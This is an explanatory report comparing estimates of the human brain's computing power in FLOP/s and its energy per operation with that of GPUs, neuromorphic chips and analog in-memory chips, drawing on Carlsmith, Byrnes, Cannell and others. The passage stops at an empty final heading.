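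The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. Computers need a balance between moving data and processing it, so a system's communication capacity is a rough guide to how much computing it can usefully do. AI Impacts counted each synaptic operation as one step along a network of connections and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing capacity for each step per second of communication capacity. If the brain had the same ratio, it would do the equivalent of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

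Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, used the same general idea to reach a much lower figure. He judged that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of a V100, a data centre chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which suggests that the brain's computing capacity might be no better either. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate. Choosing a different machine for comparison changes the estimate by a factor of 100 to 3,000, so the method can't yet narrow the range.

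### Carlsmith's conclusions

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. The requirement could well lie between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

He also says that experts have no consensus on the matter, and that those who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures than their field as a whole. He thinks the considerations that point below his mechanistic range are stronger than those that point above it. The brain's noise and redundancy suggest that modelling every neuron may be more than is needed, and evolution faced limits on energy, volume and growth that don't constrain an engineer in the same way. He adds, though, that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing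 is enough than that it is necessary.

His two probabilities concern running a mind that somebody has already created. Hardware that meets the estimate may still fall short in other ways, such as memory or the speed of moving data.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and later estimates

People have been making these estimates since at least 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann treated each of 10^10 nerve cells as handling about 14 bits a second and got roughly 10^11 bits per second for the brain. Moravec's 1988 estimate, based on the retina, was 10^14 calculations per second. Most later authors multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second and got 10^16 operations per second.

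In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 10^14 connections, each making 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated about 10^16 synaptic events per second. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he thought that emulating the brain would take 1,000 calculations per event, or 10^19 per second, but that 10^16 would be enough for a machine that reproduced the function of each brain region. He supported the lower figure with functional estimates of 10^14 to 10^15, based on sound localisation and a simulated piece of cerebellum.

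Kurzweil counted every connection as active every five milliseconds, the time a neuron takes to reset after a spike. That is far more often than the brain's energy supply allows. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same 10^14 connections perform only 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, so Kurzweil's figure was probably two or three orders of magnitude too high.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) makes the same mistake. It estimates that the brain performs between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s by assuming that neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest that their recovery time allows. Assuming one spike per second instead would lower the estimate to between 8.6 × 10^13 and 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range.

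Estimates also differ because researchers model the brain in different amounts of detail. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would require anywhere from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Most participants they polled at a workshop on brain emulation expected the necessary level of detail to lie between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model of the cell's metabolism, at 10^25 FLOP/s. Emulation is a more demanding goal than Carlsmith's because it must reproduce the brain's internal workings, while he asks only for the same performance.

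*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, from a published range of 10^15 to 10^17, and states that the question of how many FLOP/s the brain performs "has no canonical answer". It uses the figure as a convenient unit for measuring the world's computing and does not claim that this many FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

### The case for fewer operations

Byrnes accepts Carlsmith's mechanistic method but uses lower inputs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues that the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15, because the higher figure doesn't account for the many neurons with far fewer synapses than the large ones in the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. These changes give 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic operations per second, and he allows one FLOP for each. He cites a model in which a cortical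 neuron mostly detects whether a cluster of neighbouring synapses is active at the same moment, which requires simple logic and no multiplication.

Byrnes also argues, more ambitiously, that simulating neurons is an inefficient way to do what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. It could also get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, but it would have to track thousands of transistors and wires, which would take orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes thinks that a program written by someone who understood the brain's learning algorithm might likewise need about 100 times fewer operations than a simulation of the brain's neurons, though he doesn't justify the exact factor.

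One real example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, about 1,000 times as fast, to match its speed. Emulators that were just good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Playing the games without perfectly copying the console therefore required a clock speed about 120 times lower.

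The analogy is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. Engineers design digital chips so that the physical details of a transistor don't affect the arithmetic, which lets programmers safely ignore them. Brains didn't evolve with that separation, and some of a neuron's messy chemistry may contribute to its computation. The programmers who wrote the good-enough emulators also had a working console that people had designed and could understand, whereas nobody understands the brain's algorithm well enough to write the shorter program.

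Still, computers already use much less computation than the brain to do some things that people find hard. Christiano remarked in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes far less computation than an insect's brain performs. Byrnes roughly checked this by comparing a superhuman chess network, which probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honey bee, which has perhaps a billion synapses. Science surely makes better use of a human brain than chess does, as Christiano also said, and he told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks. A machine that matched people at everything would have to match them at those tasks too.

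Byrnes settles on 10^14 FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU of the time, can do nearly as much, at 8.3 × 10^13. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with that card could run an AI at human speed that does science as well as von Neumann. That probability assumes people have had a few years to make the AI efficient after learning how to build it. The median of 108 answers to a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17, about 3,000 times Byrnes's figure, although he notes that the question set a much lower bar for the AI.

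Yudkowsky's estimate is much lower than Byrnes's. He said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a chip from 1982, and that humans might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes found no written argument for this, and he thought it was a plausible objection that a 286 is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed.

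Byrnes's main worry about his estimate is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and will compensate with brute force. The first human-level systems could then need far more than 10^14 FLOP/s, and the requirement might stay high for years.

### The case for more operations

Some evidence suggests that a neuron is much more complicated than simple models assume. In a 2021 study, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained deep neural networks to predict when a detailed computer model of a rat's cortical neuron would fire, given the timing of the spikes arriving at its synapses. They needed networks of five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors, whose slow currents let nearby inputs reinforce one another, from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculates that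 using one of the deep networks for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With 10^11 neurons, that is 10 million operations per neuron every millisecond, compared with 4 to 40 for a leaky integrate-and-fire model.

The result shows that one kind of network needs many operations to imitate a neuron, but another kind may need fewer. Aaron Spieler and colleagues later matched the same neuron model with fewer than 10,000 trainable parameters, where the earlier networks had millions. Their network keeps slowly fading memories of its inputs, which suits what a neuron does. At roughly two FLOP per parameter every millisecond, it would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 3 × 10^17 for the 16 billion neurons of the cortex. That is 500 to 3,000 times less than before, for the same simulated neuron. The lower figure is still above Carlsmith's range, and it rests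 on a large and elaborate simulated neuron. The work doesn't establish how much of that complexity a brain needs to think.

Another objection is that Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike passes through it. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and steps of a millisecond, they make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. Carlsmith calls the idea that one can skip the idle synapses the "sparse FLOPs assumption".

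A reply under Byrnes's post, apparently by Jacob Cannell, applies this objection to the gaming GPU. Its author agrees that the brain carries out about 10^14 synaptic operations a second but points out that they are very sparse. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, in which it works through a full grid of numbers whether or not they are zero. Each neuron in the cortex connects to at most a tenth of its neighbours, so a grid with a place for every possible local connection would have 10^15 entries, most of them zero. The GPU would have to go through the whole grid about 100 times a second to keep up with the timing of the spikes:

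10^15 entries × 100 passes per second = 10^17 operations per second

By this estimate, it takes 1,000 dense operations to do the work of each useful one, and a single RTX 4090 is far too slow. The reply adds that the card couldn't fetch the numbers from memory fast enough either. Another commenter, a computer engineer, reached a similar total of 7 × 10^16 operations per second by assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second.

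Byrnes answers that these figures assume a program with one virtual neuron for every real one. The brain may represent a thought by activating a few neurons out of a huge pool, but a program could give the thought a serial number instead. Neurons in the cortex also form closely connected columns of about 100, and a programmer who knew what a column does might write it as one unit. Neurons are so slow that the brain can't use methods that take more than a few steps in a row, but a chip can. Byrnes therefore considers much of the brain's sparse wiring a workaround that a program doesn't need to copy.

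Cannell thinks that a circuit that is efficient to run is never also compact, so the brain saves operations by having a very large number of synapses and using few of them at a time. Byrnes tested this against GPT-3. He estimated that one pass forwards and backwards through the model takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the brain does 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts, that tenth uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP in 0.3 seconds, about the time it takes to have a thought. GPT-3 would then do ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's view suggests. Cannell put GPT-3's figure closer to 8 × 10^11 and considered it roughly equal to the brain's, given the uncertainty. Both calculations depend on equating one pass through GPT-3 with a third of a second of human thought, which is little more than a guess.

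Cannell and Byrnes are partly answering different questions. Cannell's 10^17 is a fair estimate for copying the brain's network onto today's GPUs, and it also applies to any AI design that needs similar sparse wiring. Byrnes's 10^14 is for a program that reaches the same abilities in whatever way suits the chip. Existing neural networks are some evidence for Byrnes's estimate, because they recognise images and produce fluent text without imitating individual neurons, but they don't show that every human ability needs so little computation. Carlsmith regards the computation wasted on zeros as an engineering problem that new hardware could reduce. That is reasonable for a long-run estimate, but less useful to a small group that has to use ordinary chips.

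### Which figure to use

A reasonable range for running one human-level mind is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with 10^15 as a middle estimate. The low end would be enough if one simple operation can replace each spike at each synapse and a program can skip idle synapses. It is the better guide to how little computing human-level AI might eventually need, though a better algorithm than the brain's could need even less.

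The high end is how much computation would be enough if neurons need fairly detailed models, or if dense hardware has to run the brain's sparse network. It is the better guide to copying a brain with current GPUs. Being confident that a computer is big enough, whatever neurons turn out to be doing, would take about 10^21 operations per second, and Carlsmith leaves a small chance that even this is too few.

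At a trillionth of a joule per operation, computing at 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of the range, would take 10 watts, half of what the brain uses. Computing at 10^17 FLOP/s, the high end, would take 100 kilowatts, enough for dozens of American homes.

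## Comparing energy per operation in neurons and digital chips

A trillionth of a joule per operation is the same as 10^12 operations per joule, which is a fair round figure for what AI chips achieve today. The brain's figure in the same unit is its estimated FLOP/s divided by its power. For the middle estimate, that is

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 J/s = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

which would make the brain about 50 times as efficient as the chip. The table does the same division for other estimates. Its last column uses 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, the peak efficiency of NVIDIA's newest data centre hardware with 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guessed would be precise enough for modelling synapses.

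| Estimate of the brain's FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP per joule | Ratio to a chip at 10^12 | Ratio to a chip at 7 × 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 50 | 7 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 5,000 | 700 |

Most of the uncertainty is about the brain. The 5,000-fold gap comes from taking the top of Carlsmith's range for synaptic operations and counting each operation as 100 FLOP. With Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, the gap is only fivefold, and with the lowest estimate, the chip is more efficient than the brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead, but it doesn't consider estimates below 10^15 FLOP/s.

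The brain's score also depends on the software it is compared with. A program that did the brain's work in a tenth of the operations would cut the score to a tenth, with no change in the brain.

### Peak and achieved efficiency of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave peak figures of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for NVIDIA's H100 and 2.1 × 10^12 for Meta's MTIA, both with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA also publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 GPUs from its current generation, Rubin. The last column below is the data centre's total speed divided by its power.

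| Number format | Peak FLOP/s of one Rubin GPU | Peak FLOP per joule for the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^13 |

These figures may be optimistic. They are based on 2,500 watts per GPU for the whole facility, but *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the GPU alone at 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a facility's peak draw is 2.44 times that of its GPUs, including the other server components, networking, cooling and power supply losses. By that estimate, each Rubin GPU would need 4,400 to 5,600 watts, and the efficiencies in the table would fall by about half. NVIDIA's data centre must have much lower overheads than Epoch AI's typical one or run its GPUs below full power.

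A chip also rarely reaches its peak speed, because its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Engineers measure this with model FLOP utilization, the useful operations a chip does per second as a share of its peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs that reached 21% when running steadily and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The B300's peak is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 21% each GPU did about 4.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If it drew 1,000 watts, the typical figure for an AI chip in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), it achieved about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, or 2 × 10^11 including the energy used by the rest of the facility. The true figures are probably a little higher, because a chip uses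 less power while waiting for data.

At the other extreme, a Rubin data centre that kept its GPUs 40% busy with 8-bit arithmetic would perform 2.8 × 10^12 operations per joule. So 10^12 is still a reasonable figure for work actually done in 2026, though it is several times too low for peak performance with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

### Synaptic operations per joule

In *More than MACs*, Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, measures the brain's efficiency in synaptic operations rather than FLOP. He divides his estimate of the brain's synaptic operations per second by 20 watts, which gives between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. The lower end seems more likely, because Lennie's energy budget for the cortex implies about 5 × 10^13 synaptic operations per second on 9 watts, or 5.6 trillion per joule.

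Olin-Ammentorp compared this with the specifications of 170 AI accelerators. Most fell below the lower estimate of 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some chips that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers came close to or passed it. He expects a digital multiplication to take no more energy than a synaptic operation within the next decade. By NVIDIA's specifications, Rubin already passes the lower estimate with 8-bit numbers, even including the data centre's overheads.

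Even if a digital multiplication and a synaptic operation take similar amounts of energy, Olin-Ammentorp thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the brain has little advantage in hardware, because a chip reaches that efficiency only under conditions the brain doesn't need. The main condition is that the chip must serve many requests at once.

### Analog signals

A synapse multiplies through a physical effect. A spike opens channels in the receiving cell, the synapse's strength determines how many open, and the resulting current represents the product. The currents from thousands of synapses add up because they all flow into the same cell. A digital chip represents each number as a row of bits and switches many transistors to multiply them. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that representing values as voltages or currents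 can save some of the energy used for this switching and for moving data.

Noise limits the precision of analog computing. If N charged particles carry a value, their number varies randomly by about √N, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles and four times as much energy. Jacob Cannell calculates in *Brain Efficiency* that an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, and that digital circuits start to use less energy than analog ones at around this precision.

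Analog values are also hard to copy exactly. A company can train a digital model once and put identical weights on a million machines, but nobody can do this with what a brain has learned. Ordinary AI chips don't use analog arithmetic. Experimental analog chips need converters to turn the results back into digital numbers, and the converters take up space and use energy.

### Sparse, event-driven firing

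By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 spikes a second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. A simulation that updates every synapse once a millisecond, as many do, performs about 1,400 times as many operations as the brain.

Sparse firing reduces the number of operations the brain performs but not the energy each one takes. An estimate like 10^14 FLOP/s, which counts a synapse only when a spike passes through it, already includes this saving. Adding the saving to the brain's advantage in operations per joule would count it twice.

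The brain needs a very large, mostly idle network to fire so sparsely, and idle neurons still use energy to maintain their resting potentials. A GPU instead has relatively few arithmetic units and keeps them as busy as possible. It can skip some zeros through structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles its speed, which is why manufacturers' "sparse" figures are often twice the "dense" ones. NVIDIA advertises 3.6 × 10^17 sparse FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers for a rack of 72 GPUs from its previous generation, Blackwell. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides this by 72 and then by two to get the dense speed of one GPU, 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

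Rubin drops this kind of sparsity. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA has replaced it with updated hardware that the company says can reach an effective 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, only 1.4 times the dense figure.

Mixture-of-experts models have a sparseness like the brain's, implemented in software. Much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small gating network sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Using 8 of 256 experts for each token takes about 3% of the arithmetic of using them all. The machine still has to store all 256, and when many users share it, their tokens go to different experts, so the chip may have to load most of them anyway.

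### Low precision

The strength of a synapse carries about 4.7 bits of information. Such low precision saves energy in digital chips because shorter numbers take fewer transistors to multiply, less memory to store, and less energy to move. Engineers have copied low precision more completely than any of the brain's other ways of saving energy. AI developers once used 32-bit numbers but now often store weights in as few as four bits.

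Using fewer bits per number yields large savings. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI. The gain is bigger on NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, where 4-bit arithmetic is almost nine times as fast as 16-bit. SemiAnalysis says NVIDIA doubled the width of the arithmetic units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers because it expected most AI work to move to them. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU is 1.6 times as fast as a Blackwell one but draws roughly twice as much power, so its efficiency has hardly changed and may have fallen.

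Low precision can make a model less accurate. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) found that switching to 4-bit numbers worsened perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 8.2% on average. Some layers worked well with four bits, while others needed eight. Rounding usually does more harm when training a model than when running one, but developers are beginning to train with 4-bit numbers too.

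Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to reduce precision further. If so, efficiency gains in chips will soon have to come from other sources, and the 40% annual improvement may become harder to sustain.

### Slow operation at low voltage

The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. Neurons signal at about 70 millivolts and chips run at up to about a volt, so if everything else were equal, a chip's signal would take up to about 200 times as much energy as a neuron's.

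At lower voltages, transistors switch more slowly and random thermal motion causes more errors. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. Running slowly saves energy per operation by allowing a lower voltage. Without that, a machine that runs at half the speed on half the power uses the same energy, because it takes twice as long to finish. Faster chips, in turn, need higher voltages. Ulmann and colleagues note that doubling a processor's clock speed from 3 to 6 gigahertz typically more than doubles its power consumption, which is the main reason clock speeds have barely risen in two decades.

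Running slowly also keeps the brain cool. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine drawing 10 watts at 1,000 cycles per second would draw 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion.

A slow machine needs many more parts to do the same amount of work in the same time. The brain has enough parts, and its synapses can all work in parallel. Chip makers can't easily copy this design, because silicon is expensive and a processor has to do a lot of work to justify its price. GPUs spread their work over thousands of arithmetic units instead of relying on an extremely fast clock, but NVIDIA still raised the clock speed from 1.9 to 2.38 gigahertz between Blackwell and Rubin.

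### Memory where the computing happens

A synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so the brain avoids the constant fetching of data that the computer scientist John Backus named the von Neumann bottleneck in 1978, as Riaz recounts.

Cannell worked out what this bottleneck would mean for a digital network the size of the brain. He assumed that its weights take up 10^15 bits, that the memory is 3 centimetres from the processor, and that moving a bit takes 10^-19 joules per nanometre. Reading every weight once would take

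10^15 bits × 10^-19 J per bit per nm × 3 × 10^7 nm = 3,000 J

A chip would need 300 kilowatts to read all the weights 100 times a second, the rate needed to keep up with the brain's timing. That is 15,000 times the brain's power, and it doesn't include the power for arithmetic. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, and it has about one output for every 10,000 weights.

The energy per bit in this calculation is, if anything, low. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a figure for fetching a 32-bit number that works out to about 40 picojoules a bit, compared with Cannell's 3. Using it would raise the total to 4 megawatts. The assumption that a computer must read every weight 100 times a second is more debatable. In the brain, a spike passes through a typical synapse less than once a second, so a computer that fetched only the weights it needed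 would use about 2 kilowatts by Cannell's figures. In practice it would use more, because memory chips deliver data in blocks and the needed weights would be scattered among unneeded ones.

A system with fewer weights than the brain has synapses would use much less power. Reading a trillion 4-bit weights 100 times a second would take about 1.2 kilowatts. If the model were a mixture of experts that used 3% of those weights at a time, this would fall to about 36 watts. So the 300 kilowatts is the power needed to run a brain-sized network in a particularly wasteful way, not a minimum for general intelligence on chips.

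Data centres reduce the problem by batching, which means loading a set of weights once and using it for many requests. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for loading the weights and m is the energy each request takes regardless. With a large batch, the k/b term almost disappears. In Cannell's example, 1,000 copies of the brain-sized network could share the weights, at about 300 watts each. He estimated in any case that it would take about 1,000 GPUs of 2021 to hold the network in memory.

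Batching makes each user wait longer, because the chip does more work before producing the next token for anyone. It also requires many users who want the same model at the same time. A brain is efficient with a batch of one, whereas a person running a single copy of a model at home incurs the whole of k, so data centres' efficiency figures are a poor guide to what that person's computer will achieve. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits running models more than arithmetic does.

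Chip designers can also put more memory on the processor itself, but the fast kind they use, SRAM, needs six transistors per bit and takes up a lot of room. An H100's largest on-chip cache holds 50 megabytes, while the separate memory beside it holds 80 gigabytes. Chips that rely mostly on SRAM therefore have to work in large groups or fetch weights from off the chip to run a large model. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times the 288 gigabytes on both Rubin and the largest accelerator in his survey.

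Keeping memory and computing together also has a disadvantage for the brain. The rest of the network can't use a synapse's machinery between spikes, whereas a GPU can use the same arithmetic units for every layer of a model and then for a different model.

### Results from neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips copy several of these methods at once. Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip, has 120 small cores that each keep their own memory, and it saves energy when signals or weights are zero. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 370-million-parameter language model to the chip. Each weight in the model's large layers is zero, or plus or minus a single value, so the chip can replace multiplication with addition and skip the third of the weights that are zero.

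A language model running on Loihi 2 used 405 millijoules to generate a token. A Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer that draws up to 15 watts, used at best 719 millijoules with an ordinary language model of 400 million parameters and 785 with one of 500 million. Both machines handled one request at a time, and Loihi 2 was almost three times as fast.

A saving of slightly less than half is modest, and some of it may not come from the brain-like design. The models on the Jetson used 16-bit weights, while the one on Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. The larger model on the Jetson was also better, averaging 51% on a set of language tests compared with 40% for the Loihi model. The Loihi figures are estimates that the researchers extrapolated from one block of the model on a single chip. They expected further optimization to improve the results. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites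 a larger saving, up to tenfold, for a model with similar weights on several Loihi 2 chips, again compared with small GPUs.

The same experiment also tested an H100, and the comparison depended heavily on how much work the GPU could do in parallel. The H100 used at least 5.5 joules per token when it ran an ordinary model of the same size and generated one token at a time. At two operations per parameter, that is about 10^8 FLOP per joule, 10,000 times below its peak, because the chip was almost idle while it waited for memory and software. It used 0.9 millijoules per token, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, when it ran the model designed for Loihi 2 and read 16,000 tokens in parallel. Loihi 2 used 3.7 millijoules per token for the same job. The GPU went from using more than ten times as much energy as the neuromorphic chip to using about a quarter as much.

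*Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) found a similar effect on a much smaller task, recognising spoken digits with networks of up to about 1,000 hidden neurons. When the Jetson processed recordings singly, it spent much of its time starting each step of the program. Processing them in larger batches cut its energy per recording by a factor of up to 20, though each answer took longer. A batch of one is the right test for a device that listens for a command, but it greatly exaggerates the advantage of neuromorphic hardware in a data centre.

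### Results from analog in-memory chips

Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore multiplies a whole grid of weights by its inputs at once, without moving the weights.

In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a chip they built at IBM and Micron whose cells are flash memory, similar to the storage in a phone. They measured up to 4.2 trillion operations per joule, with noise equivalent to using 3-bit weights. They then loaded the chip with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10, which tests sorting small pictures into ten categories, the network scored 95.96% on the chip and 96.39% in ordinary software. With 100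 categories, accuracy fell more, from 79.8% in software to 76.57% on the chip.

The table shows some of the other chips in the comparison. Its figures for operations per joule are for the part of each chip that multiplies the grid.

| Chip | Weights it holds | Trillion operations per joule | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory, 2026 | 25 million | 4.2 | Small images |
| Resistive memory, 2025 | 66,000 | 20.7 | Handwritten digits |
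| Phase-change memory, 2023 | 9 million | 20 | Speech recognition |
| SRAM with digital arithmetic, 2026 | 131,000 | 63 | None given |

The most efficient chip holds very few weights, and its efficiency figure leaves out the energy for reloading them. The title of the paper describing it gives 444 trillion operations per joule, seven times what the chip achieves with 8-bit numbers. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) also gives a high range in its title, for a circuit that runs an older kind of network for processing sequences.

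At 4.2 trillion operations per joule, the flash chip is less efficient than a Rubin data centre at peak efficiency using 8-bit numbers. But the chip could maintain its efficiency with a batch of one, when a GPU falls far below its peak. It is also a prototype made with a much older manufacturing process, and it has plenty of circuitry that a finished product would leave out.

### Moving from small networks to large ones

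A small network fits on one chip, so an in-memory design can avoid moving its weights. A large network has to be spread over many chips, and sending signals between them takes energy that a single-chip measurement leaves out. Narayanan and colleagues write that earlier analog chips had not shown a way to reach the capacity that modern models need. Their chip holds about 5 million weights per square millimetre, at least ten times the density of the others they compared. A model with a trillion weights would still need 200,000 square millimetres, or about three full-sized silicon wafers. At the same density, 10^14 synapses would cover 20 square metres.

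The energy figures also tend to cover only the multiplication of inputs by fixed weights. In the image test, the flash chip did this part and ordinary software did everything else. A language model also has to store a record of the text it is processing, and this record grows with every token. Flash suits weights that rarely change, but it is poorly suited to storing this record or to training, which changes the weights constantly, because writing to flash means erasing a block and carefully programming the cells again. A large model would need conventional memory and processors alongside the analog arrays, and their energy use would reduce the overall saving.

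Errors could be another obstacle. The flash chip lost about seven times as much accuracy with 100 categories as with ten. A large language model passes its results through many more layers and builds each new token on the previous ones, so errors could accumulate. Training a model to tolerate noise may help, but neither image test shows how well that would work for long chains of reasoning.

Event-driven chips save the most energy when there are few events to process. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites a vision chip called Speck that uses between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts on typical tasks, partly because most of what a camera sees doesn't change from one moment to the next. A language model's layers, by contrast, require new computation for every token. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs and handle the tasks that suit them. A small group that wants to run a large model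 today would still have to use ordinary digital chips, at whatever efficiency is possible for a single user.

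## Checking whether the brain is near the physical limits of efficiency

Ordinary chips will become more efficient, but physics limits how far they can improve. If the brain uses much more energy than physics requires, machines could eventually do its work on a tiny fraction of 20 watts. If it is already near the limits, matching its efficiency will be hard and may take hardware built like a brain, with memory and computation in the same place. Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is near the limits, at least for the kinds of computer people know how to build.

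### The Landauer limit and what it leaves out

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that erasing one bit of information releases:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 3 × 10^-21 joules, or about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total number of possible states can't fall. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, so the surroundings must gain states, which means they heat up.

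Working devices use far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit of about 0.02 eV. In a conventional circuit, all the energy that represents a bit turns into heat when the circuit erases it. A bit represented by 0.02 eV is useless, because random thermal motion makes it wrong 49% of the time. By Cannell's figures, 0.1 eV cuts the error rate to about 1%, and fast, reliable switching takes about 1 eV, some 50 times the limit. Precise analog signals take even more, because they use many charged particles and each one needs energy. Sending a signal along a wire also takes energy, and a longer wire takes more.

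### Cannell's calculation

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments, each of which copies the bit from the one before. Each segment is about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. If each copy takes 1 eV, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules, or about 10 with weaker signals and complex error correction. Real wires on chips use similar amounts. Cannell applies the same energy per nanometre to the brain's axons and dendrites, the fibres that carry signals out of and into neurons. At an average of 10 bits per second, they need at least 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.

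He then treats each synaptic operation as an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision, which takes about 100,000 charged particles. At 0.1 eV each, one operation takes

100,000 × 0.1 eV = 10,000 eV ≈ 1.6 × 10^-15 J

so 10^14 operations per second need 0.16 watts. Cannell gives a range of 0.1 to 1 watt. He chose eight bits partly because artificial neural networks seem to need five to eight bits per parameter to learn well. He also points out that the number of ions that cross the membrane at a typical synapse is about what his calculation predicts.

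Wires and synapses together would therefore need 1 or 2 watts at most. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts and concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a device of its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and could use less energy, and he thinks the brain's radius is probably about ten times what it needs to be. He attributes the extra size partly to the need to shed heat. He calculates that if the brain could lose heat only by radiation, it would get hot enough to boil the blood, and a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach 1,180 kelvin.

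### Yudkowsky's half a million

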